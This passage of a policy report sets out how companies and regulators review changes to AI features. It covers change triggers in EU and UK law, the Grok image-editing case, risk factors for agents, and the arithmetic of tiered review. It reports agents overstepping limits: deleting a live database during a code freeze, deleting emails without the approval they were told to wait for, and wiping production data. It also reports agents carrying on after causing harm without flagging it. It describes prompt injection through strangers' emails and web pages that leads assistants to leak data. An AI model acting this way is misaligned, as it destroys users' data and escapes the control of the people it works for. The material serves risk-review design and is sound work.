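| EU AI Act | A change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | Assesses a high-risk system again | Applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Reason to think that the case for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined" | Updates its safety report on the model, before release if it chose to make the change | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
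| EU Digital Services Act | New functions "likely to have a critical impact on the risks identified" | Assesses the risks before deployment, and at least once a year | In force for the largest platforms and search engines |
| UK Online Safety Act | "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation" | Assesses the effects of the change before making it | In force since March 2025 for illegal content |

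Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" triggers a new review. As with FDA's plans, changes that the company described and assessed at the start don't need one. Barnes & Thornburg's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* (2026) sets out the postponed dates shown in the table. The rules for listed uses, such as hiring and education, were originally due to apply from August 2026.

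An ordinary email assistant probably isn't high risk under the AI Act, but a customer who adapted it to rank job applicants could take on the legal duties of the system's provider. The Act also exempts many high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless they later change significantly, so their makers have a reason to describe each change as small.

The code of practice covers models, not the products built on them, but giving a model access to new tools can trigger an update to its safety report. This is sensible because a model is more dangerous when it can send email.

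The UK trigger has the most detailed guidance. Section 9(4) of the *Online Safety Act 2023* contains the duty for illegal content, and section 11(4) a matching one for services that children are likely to use. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, says in its *Risk assessment guidance and risk profiles* that a change is very likely to be significant if it alters the risk factors in the company's last assessment. Examples include a new function, a new machine-learning model in a system that recommends posts, and a change in staff numbers that affects the company's ability to deal with risk. Very minor or routine changes don't count.

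Ofcom also considers a service's size. It says a relatively minor change to a large service is likely to have a significant impact, while a small service might need to change much more to have one. The American minimal-risk test does not adjust for size.

### Grok's image editing

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people. Some used it to undress the people in them, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more.

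Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later, partly to determine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service (Ofcom, 2026). *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a summary by the law firm Katten, links the duty to update the assessment to the introduction or modification of Grok.

Under Ofcom's guidance, image editing on X seems to have clearly needed a new review, because it was a new function on a very large service and made certain crimes much easier to commit. A product team might have seen it as a small step, since X already had a chatbot that could make pictures and editing took little new code. But the team would have badly underestimated what people could do with it.

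If a company leaves a feature out of its risk assessment, it has nothing to compare a later change with. Vergnolle reports that X has published three yearly risk reports under the Digital Services Act and that none assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included the feature because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system.

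It can also be unclear which company has the duty, because a separate firm, xAI, provides Grok. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom also asked xAI for information, but has warned that current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots. The duties for the same image editor could therefore differ depending on whether people use it inside a social network or in its own app.

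Neither regulator has decided whether X broke the rules. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, was still open and had produced no provisional finding. Ofcom had narrowed it to the duties on illegal content, which include the prior assessment, and had set aside the duties to protect children without making findings, after X fixed a flaw in its age checks that was not directly related to the Grok reports. Vergnolle treats the European Commission's investigation as still open in December.

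By 15 January, three days after Ofcom opened its investigation, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. That suggests publicity and the threat of a penalty can make a company change a feature quickly. It doesn't show that the duty to assess changes in advance works, since the images already existed. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so a large fine in this case might persuade other companies to take the duty more seriously.

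Such cases may become more common. In October, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had met its risk assessment duties (Ofcom, *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026).

### Four small changes to the email assistant

Image editing was a single change that somebody could have stopped, but a product can also become dangerous through several changes that each look harmless.

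Suppose the email assistant passes a full review when it can only draft replies for the user to send. Over the next four months, its team makes these changes:

| Month | Change | Why it looks minor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant remembers facts from earlier emails | The user still reads every draft |
| 2 | It can read the user's calendar | It can't alter appointments, and the user still reads every draft |
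| 3 | It answers existing contacts without asking for confirmation | These people already know the user |
| 4 | It runs on a newer model | Its functions are the same, and it writes better |

In month 5, a client asks whether the user is free on Thursday. The assistant sees a job interview in the calendar and remembers from another conversation that the interview is with the client's main competitor. It sends the client a friendly reply saying that the user has a job interview with that competitor on Thursday.

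All four changes contributed. Without the calendar, the assistant would not have known about Thursday, and without its memory, it would not have known who the interview was with. The older model would have written only that Thursday was impossible. If the user had seen the draft, they would have deleted the explanation. A reviewer who judged each change on its own would not have examined any of the 11 possible combinations of two or more changes.

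A good list of risky features would catch automatic sending in month 3. But a team can split that change too, by automatically sending only meeting confirmations at first, then short replies, then everything else.

Small increases in risk also compound. Suppose the company requires a full review for any change that raises the expected rate of damaging messages by more than 50 percent. If each of the four changes raises the rate by 40 percent, none of them gets a full review. Together, though, they raise the rate to about 3.8 times the original.

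### Three ways to catch the total

A company could compare each new version with the one that last had a full review, limit the number of minor changes between full reviews, or put an expiry date on every approval. In the example, the three remedies would work at different times:

| Remedy | When it requires a full review | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the last full review, using the 50 percent threshold | Month 2, when the rate would reach 1.96 times the original | The team underestimates the risk |
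| Allow three minor changes | Month 4, before the new model launches | The team bundles its changes |
| Let approval expire after six months | Month 6, after the client has read the email | Reviewers renew the approval without looking closely |

The most direct remedy is to compare the changed feature with the version that last had a full review, and regulators already use versions of this approach. FDA compares a device with the version it last cleared, and Ofcom refers to the risks in a company's last assessment. The UK's *Communications Act 2003*, as originally passed, applied the idea to public teletext, a service of text pages shown on television. It treated changes made over as much as three years as one change if together they made the service materially different in character.

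The company has to measure the total increase since the last full review. If every light approval resets the comparison, the company would again be judging one 40 percent increase at a time. Somebody also has to estimate the total honestly. If the email team estimated each increase at 10 percent, the total would come to about 46 percent, and the assistant would never get another full review.

A limit on the number of minor changes doesn't depend on anybody's estimate, but a new font counts as much as a new memory. The company could instead count only changes to what the assistant can read, what it can do, and which model it runs on. All four changes in the example would count, while fonts and shorter summaries would not. The team could still try to combine several counted changes in one submission, so the company would have to count each one separately.

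An expiry date is the slowest remedy here, but it can catch features the others miss, including those whose teams never reported a change and those that have become riskier because attackers have learned a new technique. A company can combine it with a change trigger, as British regulation does. Wiggin's *Risk Assessments* quotes Ofcom's reminder that platforms should review their assessments at least yearly and must update them before making any significant change.

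Expiry dates also create a lot of work. A company with 600 live features and six-month approvals would face 1,200 renewals a year, or about five every working day. Its reviewers would probably treat them much as IRBs treated yearly re-review. If approvals expired only for the 60 riskiest features, the company would face 120 renewals a year, or about one every two working days. Reviewers would then have time to test the live product and read a list of every change since the last full review.

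For a feature like the email assistant, the comparison should be the main rule because it catches the problem earliest. The limit protects against optimistic estimates, and the expiry date protects against changes nobody reported.

An expired approval also needs a consequence. The IRB that suspended a device trial could not stop the researchers from continuing for another six weeks. A software company can set the assistant's permission to send email to switch off automatically on the expiry date. The assistant could then still write drafts, but it could not send them until someone reviewed the feature again.

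## What makes an agentic feature high risk

A company that wants to reserve its closest review for its riskiest features has to be able to recognise them. The word "agentic" isn't enough to identify them, because it applies to any feature that takes actions, whether it renames holiday photos or pays bills. Several groups have published lists of what makes an agent risky. The lists overlap, but some products already on sale would count as high risk under one list and not under another.

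### Eight factors and how to score them

The first five factors below come mainly from the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that use agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adds the number of people a failure could affect. Neither list covers how vulnerable those people are or how soon somebody would notice the harm, though both factors matter for public products.

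| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Shows something to the user | Changes things that only the user relies on | Sends, pays, publishes, grants access, or changes things other people rely on |
| Whether the result can be undone | The user can undo it in a minute | Staff can restore it, and have tested that they can | Nobody can fully undo it |
| Private data it can read | None | Ordinary personal or company data, such as a calendar | Private messages, passwords, or health or financial records |
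| Strangers' content it reads | None | Only content that staff have checked | Anything an outsider can write, such as emails or web pages |
| Time it runs unattended | A person approves every action | Up to an hour between checks | More than an hour |
| People it could affect | Fewer than 100 | 100 to 100,000 | More than 100,000 |
| How vulnerable they are | Trained staff | Adults in general | Children, or people who are ill or in crisis |
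| When somebody would notice harm | The same day | Within a month | Later, or never |

The cut-offs are illustrative, and a company would choose its own. Reviewers should score what the software allows, even if the feature is unlikely to do it. An assistant with permission to delete emails permanently scores high on the second row even if its instructions tell it never to delete anything.

Two reviewers could still disagree about whether a result can be undone. In a case study that IMDA published, the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles 60 percent of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, because Dayos considers them fully reversible. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer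 must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes and "permission modifications".

A reviewer might struggle to tell an access request from a permission modification. Also, if the agent gives the wrong person access to the payroll, staff can withdraw the access in seconds but can't undo the disclosure of salaries that person has already seen. For both reasons, the question in the table is about the result rather than the setting.

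The count of people affected should include those who never chose to use the feature. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a reported case in which an agent used a gym's booking system to remove another member from a waitlist.

For the last row, the reviewer needs to know who could notice the harm. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In the reports that showed whether and when users noticed the harm, 83 percent noticed at once, 10 percent noticed later and 8 percent never did. These figures probably overstate how often users notice, because people can't report harm they haven't noticed. The cases in which users never noticed came from security researchers. In 68 percent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

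A company could test the table by having two reviewers separately score the same 20 old features, then rewriting any row where their scores often differ.

### Where the published schemes disagree

Most schemes weigh autonomy heavily but measure it differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs everything. At levels 2 to 4 the user is a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver who steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission. At level 5 the user is an observer who can only watch or press an emergency off-switch. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead adapts a scale for self-driving cars. Its six levels depend on how much the system can do by itself and how much oversight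 it needs.

The two scales number their levels differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, treats level 3 on the car-based scale as equivalent to level 2 on the other. Scales also use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, includes one that calls the AI a "consultant" at level 2, whereas Feng and colleagues call the user a consultant at level 3. If a form asks for an "autonomy level" without naming the scale, nobody will be able to compare the answers. Asking how long the feature runs between checks avoids this problem.

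The schemes also differ on whether autonomy is dangerous by itself. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design choice, separate from what the agent can do, and give the example of an agent that runs in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator. Liu and colleagues put every level 5 agent in the highest of their three tiers, which would probably include both the calculator agent and a surgical robot. IMDA treats autonomy as making mistakes more likely, and permissions and irreversibility as making them worse. IMDA's approach seems more sensible, because a likely mistake may still be trivial.

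Incident figures give the stricter view less support than they first appear to. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events. Among the events in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 54 percent of cases with fully autonomous agents and 8 percent of cases with agents that needed approval. Kumar and colleagues warn that this difference doesn't show an effect of autonomy. Only two of the approval cases were real-world attacks or accidents. The rest were weaknesses that somebody had found or demonstrated, and demonstrating a weakness rarely harms anyone.

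IMDA and ARC also differ on content from strangers. IMDA lists exposure to outside systems as a risk, partly because attackers can plant instructions in what an agent reads, but none of ARC's twelve factors covers who wrote the material. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave speed, scale and reversibility out of their score for an agent's impact, though they suggest that adding these factors could improve it.

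### What developers disclose

A company that buys an agent may be unable to fill in the table. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information, as of the end of 2025, about the 30 agents they studied, including eight safety items for each. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety items, or 56 percent.

Only four of the 30 agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, in which a developer describes a system's risks and test results. The team found no internal safety test results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Nine had published capability scores. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls this sort of disclosure "dangerously lagging".

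Some companies test privately, so an empty entry doesn't prove that a developer skipped the test. However, a reviewer can't use results that the developer won't share. When Staufer and colleagues invited corrections, they received substantive comments on only four agents.

The gaps matter most for highly autonomous agents. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser that clicks and types for its user, has one of the highest autonomy ratings in the survey. Security researchers showed in 2025 that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command. Perplexity has published research on preventing such attacks, but the team found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no outside testing. If a supplier won't answer the question behind a row in the table, the reviewer should score that row as high.

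### Three accidents

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database. According to Kumar and colleagues, it did so during a freeze on code changes and despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion in a post cited in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). The first row of the table would have flagged the agent before launch because it could change something other people relied on.

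In 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had told it to wait for her approval. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports her explanation that the agent lost this instruction when it summarised their earlier conversation.

Reviewers using the row on undoing results would have flagged the permission to delete. The row on unattended time would have helped them find a subtler weakness, that her approval step was only a sentence in a chat. Reviewers should count an approval step only if the software blocks the action until the user agrees. IMDA gives similar advice, reasoning that agents may bypass or "forget" written instructions.

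In the third accident, an agent deleted a television company's final cut of a Swedish reality competition, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. The agent was unsupervised and had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. It would have scored high on what it could do and on unattended time. A reviewer who reached the second row would have asked whether anyone had tested restoring the files.

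Closer supervision might not have been enough. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) reports that in April a coding agent wiped another company's database in nine seconds. Someone watching would have had little chance of stopping it. Removing the agent's permission to delete data or keeping a copy it can't reach is more reliable.

The right factor is easy to pick out after an accident. Many agents with permission to delete things have never destroyed anything important, so the same rows would also flag many harmless features. Still, the three cases suggest that reviewers should worry about ordinary mistakes as well as attackers. Kumar and colleagues list 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them caused real harm, although harmless accidents are much less likely to become public.

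### Why factors combine

Some abilities are far more dangerous together than apart. Suppose the email assistant can read private messages, read emails from strangers, and send emails. A prompt injection in a stranger's email could then make the assistant send private information to an outside address.

This attack works only if the assistant has all three abilities. Without access to private data, it might send nonsense but would have nothing private to leak. If it never read strangers' content, an outsider would have nowhere to hide the instruction. If it couldn't send anything, the instruction might spoil a summary but couldn't leak the data.

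Researchers demonstrated a leak of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. A crafted email could make Copilot pass on data while the user was asking about something else, even if the user never clicked anything in the email. Kumar and colleagues classify this as a demonstration because nobody has documented harm to a customer.

A company can remove whichever ability its users will miss least. For example, it could block the assistant from reading old messages while it answers a stranger, or from sending a reply until the user has read it. Reviewers need to look for every way an agent could pass on data, which may include posting in a shared document or opening a web address chosen by an outsider. A later update can supply the missing ability, which is another reason to compare each version with the last one that had a full review.

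Total harm also depends on reach multiplied by the time it takes to notice a problem. At the rates assumed earlier, the self-sending assistant sends about 50 damaging messages a day, so it will send about 50 if somebody notices within a day and about 1,500 if noticing takes 30 days. Halving the time to notice prevents as much harm as halving the error rate.

### Adding up scores or letting one factor decide

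Adding up a score for each factor is the simplest way to assign a tier, but low scores on harmless factors can hide a high score on a dangerous one.

ARC scores twelve factors from 1 to 3. Suppose an agent permanently deletes old backups of a company's public website, and a member of staff approves each deletion. It scores 3 for irreversibility, 2 because it can change content, and 1 for each of the other ten factors, which makes 15. A decision-support tool that only gives advice scores 17 in an example from Liu and colleagues, so by total score it looks riskier than the agent. Both average less than 1.5, the scheme's threshold for medium risk, even though the agent has the maximum score for irreversibility.

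Liu and colleagues avoid this with a forcing rule, under which a single 3 puts an agent in the top tier. The backup agent goes there, and so does the advice tool, because it reads sensitive data. The scheme also includes an average, but it never changes the result. Any agent with a 3 is high risk, any agent with a 2 is at least medium, and only an agent with twelve 1s can be low.

The disadvantage is that the rule puts many agents in the top tier, including four of the seven types in the paper's examples. It puts none of the seven in the lowest tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may seem too restrictive, but argue that flagging a danger early gives developers a chance to build in protection. That is a good argument for flagging it, but a panel with limited time still has to review everything flagged.

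The problem grows with the number of factors that can force a full review. If each of twelve factors had an independent 10 percent chance of scoring 3, about 72 percent of features would need a full review. With three such factors, about 27 percent would. High scores tend to occur together, which would lower both figures.

Each scoring mistake also matters more under a forcing rule. In another of the paper's examples, a purchasing agent scores 1 for what it may do, although that score is meant for agents that only read or advise. Agents with full authority to carry out transactions should score 3, which would move this one from the middle tier to the top. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective. A product team with a deadline will probably apply the rubric as loosely as the people who wrote it did here.

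A reasonable compromise is to let a few dangers force a full review and add up the scores for everything else. These three seem to deserve it:

1. The feature can do something that nobody can fully undo.
2. It can read private data, reads strangers' content, and has a way to send information out.
3. It advises or acts for children, or for people who are ill or in crisis, on something that could seriously harm them.

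The version of the email assistant that only writes drafts would fall under none of these rules, even though it reads private messages and strangers' emails. The version that sends emails itself falls under the first two. An approval prompt shouldn't exempt it from the first, because users may approve messages without reading them, which Feng and colleagues call "meaningless rubber stamping".

The first rule will apply to some trivial features, such as one that sends birthday greetings. This is a drawback, but an exception for "minor" messages would bring back the arguments about judgement that the table is meant to avoid.

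### A health adviser, a coding agent and a shopping agent

Suppose an app answers teenagers' health questions. It can read what they tell it and look things up on trusted medical sites, but it can't send, book or change anything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score an agent's impact from 0 to 5, and an agent that can only observe gets 0. But they also describe agents that affect the world through people who act on the agents' output. A reviewer who put the app in that group would give it at least 2. The score therefore depends on whether the reviewer counts giving advice as affecting the world.

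Harm that results when a person acts on a feature's advice should count towards its risk. A 15-year-old might ask whether he can stop taking his epilepsy tablets because they make him sleepy. If the app wrongly tells him he can, he may have a seizure, even though the app has changed no records and spent no money. Kumar and colleagues list 36 events in which a person acted on an AI's output, and 31 of them involved real harm. These events show that a read-only feature can hurt people, but not how often advice is harmful, because such cases mostly become public after somebody gets hurt.

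The adviser needs full review under the third rule. ARC would probably also put it in the top tier because it handles health data, but none of its factors mentions age. The same app might need only a lighter check if only pharmacists used it. As with minimal risk, the right level of review depends on whose life the reviewer has in mind. The adviser also scores high on the last row of the table, because a teenager may never tell anyone what the app said.

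The second case is an agent that writes code for a company's 50 engineers. Although the agent is internal and its few users are all trained adults, it can affect every customer if it has the password to a live database. Liu and colleagues sort coding agents into four groups, from tools that only suggest code to agents connected to live systems. An agent's group is a much better guide to its risk than the number of engineers who use it.

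A light review is probably enough if the agent works on a separate copy of the code and an engineer checks each change before release. The copy has to be actually separate, because in the cases Zhong and colleagues examined, 42 percent of the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the reports showed whether the files could be recovered, 40 percent of the harm was at least partly permanent. An agent on an engineer's laptop may also read saved passwords, open code written by strangers, and connect to the internet. It would then meet the second rule, even without access to the live database.

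The third case is a shopping agent that buys household goods and has a $50 spending limit. The reviewer should first ask what the limit covers. If it applies to each purchase, a fault that makes the agent order the same $50 item 40 times could cost the user $2,000. Requiring approval for payments above a set amount, which IMDA gives as an example, wouldn't prevent this either. A monthly limit would, provided the payment system enforces it and the agent can't raise it.

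Even a monthly limit only caps what each user can lose. If a million people use the agent and one fault spends everyone's allowance, they lose $50 million in total. The limit also doesn't prevent non-financial harms, such as leaking a user's home address. The agent has access to the user's address and card details, reads product pages written by strangers, and submits forms to sellers, so it meets the second rule.

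Whether a purchasing feature meets the first rule depends on what it buys and how it pays. A shop will usually take back a kettle, but a cryptocurrency payment is normally final. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* lists an incident in which fraudulent prompts allegedly led a trading agent to transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet.

As described, the shopping agent needs a full review. The company could change that by limiting it to refundable goods, ordinary card payments, and sellers whose product pages staff have checked. If the software enforced those restrictions, the agent would trigger none of the three rules, and its total score could decide the tier.

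## A tiered review process worked through with numbers

A company that knows which features need a full review still needs enough reviewer hours to do them. Suppose a company ships 200 changes a month, ranging from new fonts to an email assistant that sends messages by itself. All figures for this company, here and below, are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. Nobody has measured catch rates like the ones used below for AI features, so a real company would have to use its own figures.

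| Assumption | Value |
|---|---:|
| Changes a month | 200 |
| Harmful changes among them | 6 |
| Reviewer time a month | 120 hours |
| Harmful changes that a 15-minute light review catches | 15% |
| Harmful changes that a 36-minute review catches | 40% |
| Harmful changes that a two-hour full review catches | 80% |

### Equal review or tiers

If reviewers treat every change alike, each gets 36 minutes. They catch 40 percent of the six harmful changes, or 2.4 a month.

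With tiers, 160 changes get 15 minutes each, which takes 40 hours, and the other 40 get two hours each, which takes 80. The total is still 120 hours. The result now depends on *s*, the share of harmful changes that sorting sends to full review. Reviewers catch 80 percent of those and 15 percent of the rest:

share caught = 0.80*s* + 0.15(1 − *s*) = 0.15 + 0.65*s*

Tiered review does better than equal review when this is more than 0.40, so *s* must be more than 0.25 ÷ 0.65, or about 38 percent.

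| How good the sorting is | Harmful changes sent to full review | Harmful changes caught, out of 6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 20% | 1.7 |
| Break-even | 38% | 2.4 |
| Good | 90% | 4.4 |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 |

Random sorting does worse than no sorting because extra review time has diminishing returns. Tiering cuts 21 minutes from the review of each of 160 changes and adds 84 minutes to each of the other 40. But reviewers catch 40 percent of harmful changes in the first 36 minutes of a review and only another 40 percent in the next 84. A company that has no idea where the harm is should therefore spread its review time evenly.

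The calculation counts all harms equally. If sorting reliably finds the worst harms and misses only mild ones, tiers could be worth having even below the break-even point.

### How the break-even moves

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Changed assumption | Break-even | Caught by tiers with 90% sorting | Caught by equal review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
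| None | 38% | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Light review catches nothing | 50% | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Full review catches 60%, not 80% | 56% | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| A 36-minute review catches 60%, not 40% | 69% | 4.4 | 3.6 |

With good sorting, light review hardly affects the total, because few harmful changes reach it. The break-even point depends most on how much reviewers find in 36 minutes. If they find most problems that quickly, a company gains much less from tiers, so it should time some reviews before building the tiers.

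The number of changes could also rise. Teams that use more AI tend to release more software but have less stable releases, according to *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (2025) by Harvey and DeBellis, who lead the long-running DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) survey of software teams. If the invented company's 200 changes became 400 and each still got at least 15 minutes, the reviewers would have time for only 11 full reviews a month, down from 40.

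### How well firms recognise risky changes

British financial firms provide real figures on sorting. Their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed more than a million technology changes that firms made in 2019, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that 1.6 percent of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8 percent of changes that firms classed as "major". Yet major changes caused only 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents.

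Those rates imply that major changes made up about 8 percent of all changes but caused 19 percent of incidents, about 2.4 times the share expected if changes had been labeled at random. If the invented company sorted its changes equally well, about 47 percent of the harmful ones would reach full review, and its reviewers would catch 2.8 harmful changes a month instead of 2.4.

That is a small benefit from running two tiers, though the comparison is rough. Only 14 percent of the incidents affected customers. Firms may also have taken more care over major changes, which would have prevented some incidents and made the label look less useful than it was. Still, a general sense that a change is "major" is probably too weak a basis for sorting changes into tiers.

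### The process, element by element

More specific questions may do better. The product team compares its new version with the one that last had a full review, and answers four questions, the first three adapted from the rules for agentic features:

1. Can the new version do anything more that nobody can fully undo?
2. Does it newly combine private data, strangers' content and a way to send information out?
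3. Does it newly advise or act for children, or for people who are ill or in crisis, on something that could seriously harm them?
4. Is this the fourth change since that review to what the feature can read, what it can do or which model it runs on?

A yes to any question sends the change to full review. Comparing versions means that a new font on an assistant that has already passed doesn't trigger another two-hour review. The rest of the process works as follows:

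| Element | Rule | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing questions | One yes means a full review | Past accidents with agents suggest the first three; nobody has measured what share of harmful changes the four would find |
| Outside confirmation | Somebody outside the product team checks the answers and confirms the tier | Moderate: an IRB manager estimated that 10 percent of studies submitted as exempt don't qualify |
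| Light review | The reviewer can approve a change or escalate it, but can't waive a full review that a question requires | None; expedited review also lets one person approve or escalate, but nobody has tested the ban on waivers |
| Deadlines | Two working days for light review and ten for full; a late case goes to the head of review and doesn't launch automatically | Indirect: patent examiners with less time granted more patents, and the law made granting the default |
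| Limit per session | Eight light reviews or two full ones | Indirect: food inspectors cited fewer violations later in the day; nothing supports these exact numbers |
| Written reason | One or two sentences for either tier | None showing that it improves decisions |

The written reason is still worth the small effort because an auditor can compare it with what the feature does. The company should require one for both tiers, so that being cautious doesn't create extra work.

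Outside confirmation is also common advice in finance. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, encourages firms to have different people approve and implement important changes. (This DORA is a European law, unrelated to the survey.) The person confirming the tier should check the software's list of permissions, which takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on how the team describes its work.

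The four questions won't send exactly 40 changes a month to full review. If they send 25, the changes with the highest risk scores can fill the other 15 places. If they send 60, full reviews alone would use all 120 hours, and the company would have to hire reviewers, delay launches, or persuade teams to drop the permission that triggered the full review. The last option is often best because it removes the danger as well as the need for a full review.

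An urgent security fix can go out before its review, which must follow within two days. Emergency changes at the British firms caused incidents 1.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than changes in general. The FCA thought this might be because firms were more alert to the risks.

The panel also needs the power to refuse, which the Zurich ethics committee lacked.

### Auditing the light tier

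To find out what light review misses, the company picks 16 of the 160 lightly reviewed changes at random each month and gives them a full review. Suppose the auditors examine *n* changes and find nothing harmful. If the true share of harmful changes is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is therefore the upper 95 percent confidence limit on *p*.

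*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who report no complications after a limited number of operations. It works for more than about 30 cases. To lower the limit to 1 percent, the company needs about 300 clean audits, which would take 19 months.

It can learn something useful sooner:

| What the company wants to rule out | Harmful share of changes that passed light review | Clean audits needed | Time at 16 a month |
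|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sorting no better than chance | 2.6% | 118 | 7 months |
| Sorting at the 38% break-even | 2.0% | 153 | 10 months |
| More than 1 in 100 harmful | 1.0% | 300 | 19 months |

These times assume that an audit always catches a harmful change. If audits catch only 80 percent of harmful changes, as other full reviews here do, each row needs a quarter more audits, and the last row would take almost two years.

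Even if sorting sends 90 percent of harmful changes to full review, 300 audits have a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one miss. One miss would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 percent, which is no reason to abandon the process.

Managers also should not treat the upper limit as their best guess. After 100 clean audits the limit is 3 percent, the same as the share of harmful changes before sorting. A manager who planned around that figure might scrap a light tier that was working well. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such deliberately cautious figures can lead to bad decisions. They recommend combining the new data with what is already known, which here would include past incidents and the results of the sorting questions.

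Auditors must choose changes at random to estimate how common harm is in the tier. If they choose the changes that look suspicious, they will probably find more harm per hour, but they can't use the result for that estimate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about testing AI models, and adds that passing a targeted set of tests doesn't certify that a model is reliable. A company can do both kinds of audit if it keeps the results separate.

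### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

The company can test full review with seeded cases, which are made-up changes with known problems, since an audit of the light tier can't show whether full review works. For example, a seeded change might be described as adding "quick replies to calendar invitations" while its permissions let the assistant write to anyone. The person who planted it can then check whether it reached full review and, if so, whether the panel noticed the permission.

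Suppose the company plants four cases a month that go to full review, and reviewers catch 38 of the 48 in a year. That is 79 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 66 and 88 percent. A year of planted cases could therefore show that the assumed 80 percent was badly wrong, but would probably not reveal a fall from 80 to 70 percent.

Seeded cases can't show how many harmful changes teams really submit, just as GAO's undercover test didn't measure how many real companies propose dangerous trials. They also can't test for a danger that nobody at the company has imagined. And the people who invent them may make the danger easier to spot than in a real proposal, whose authors may not have noticed it.

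### What the checks cost

The original 120 hours did not include this checking. If confirming a tier takes three minutes, confirming the tiers of 200 changes takes 10 hours a month. The 16 audits take 32 hours and the four seeded cases take 8, so the whole process takes 170 hours.

A fair comparison gives equal review the same 170 hours, or 51 minutes per change. If the catch rate rises in a straight line between 36 minutes and two hours, equal review would catch 47 percent of harmful changes, or 2.8 a month. The break-even point rises from 38 to about 49 percent, so sorting as good as the British firms' "major" label would do slightly worse than equal review.

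Tiers with 90 percent sorting would still catch 4.4. The audits are expensive, but without them the company would not know whether its sorting was closer to 90 percent or 40 percent. It could do fewer audits after the first few hundred, as long as it returns to the original rate when it changes the questions.

### Releasing a feature in stages

Even with good sorting, this company would miss about 1.6 harmful changes a month. Staged release, in which a small share of users gets a feature first, can limit the damage.

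The arithmetic is the same as for audits. If a feature harms somebody once in 10,000 sessions, a trial needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance that the harm appears at least once. That takes a month with 1,000 users who each have one session a day, and about seven hours with 100,000.

The email assistant described earlier has ten million users, sends five messages a day for each, and does real damage with one message in a million. Suppose each stage lasts a week:

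| Users in the stage | Messages sent | Harm rate that a clean week would rule out | Damaging messages to expect |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 35,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million | 3.5 |
| 1 million | 35 million | 1 in 12 million | 35 |

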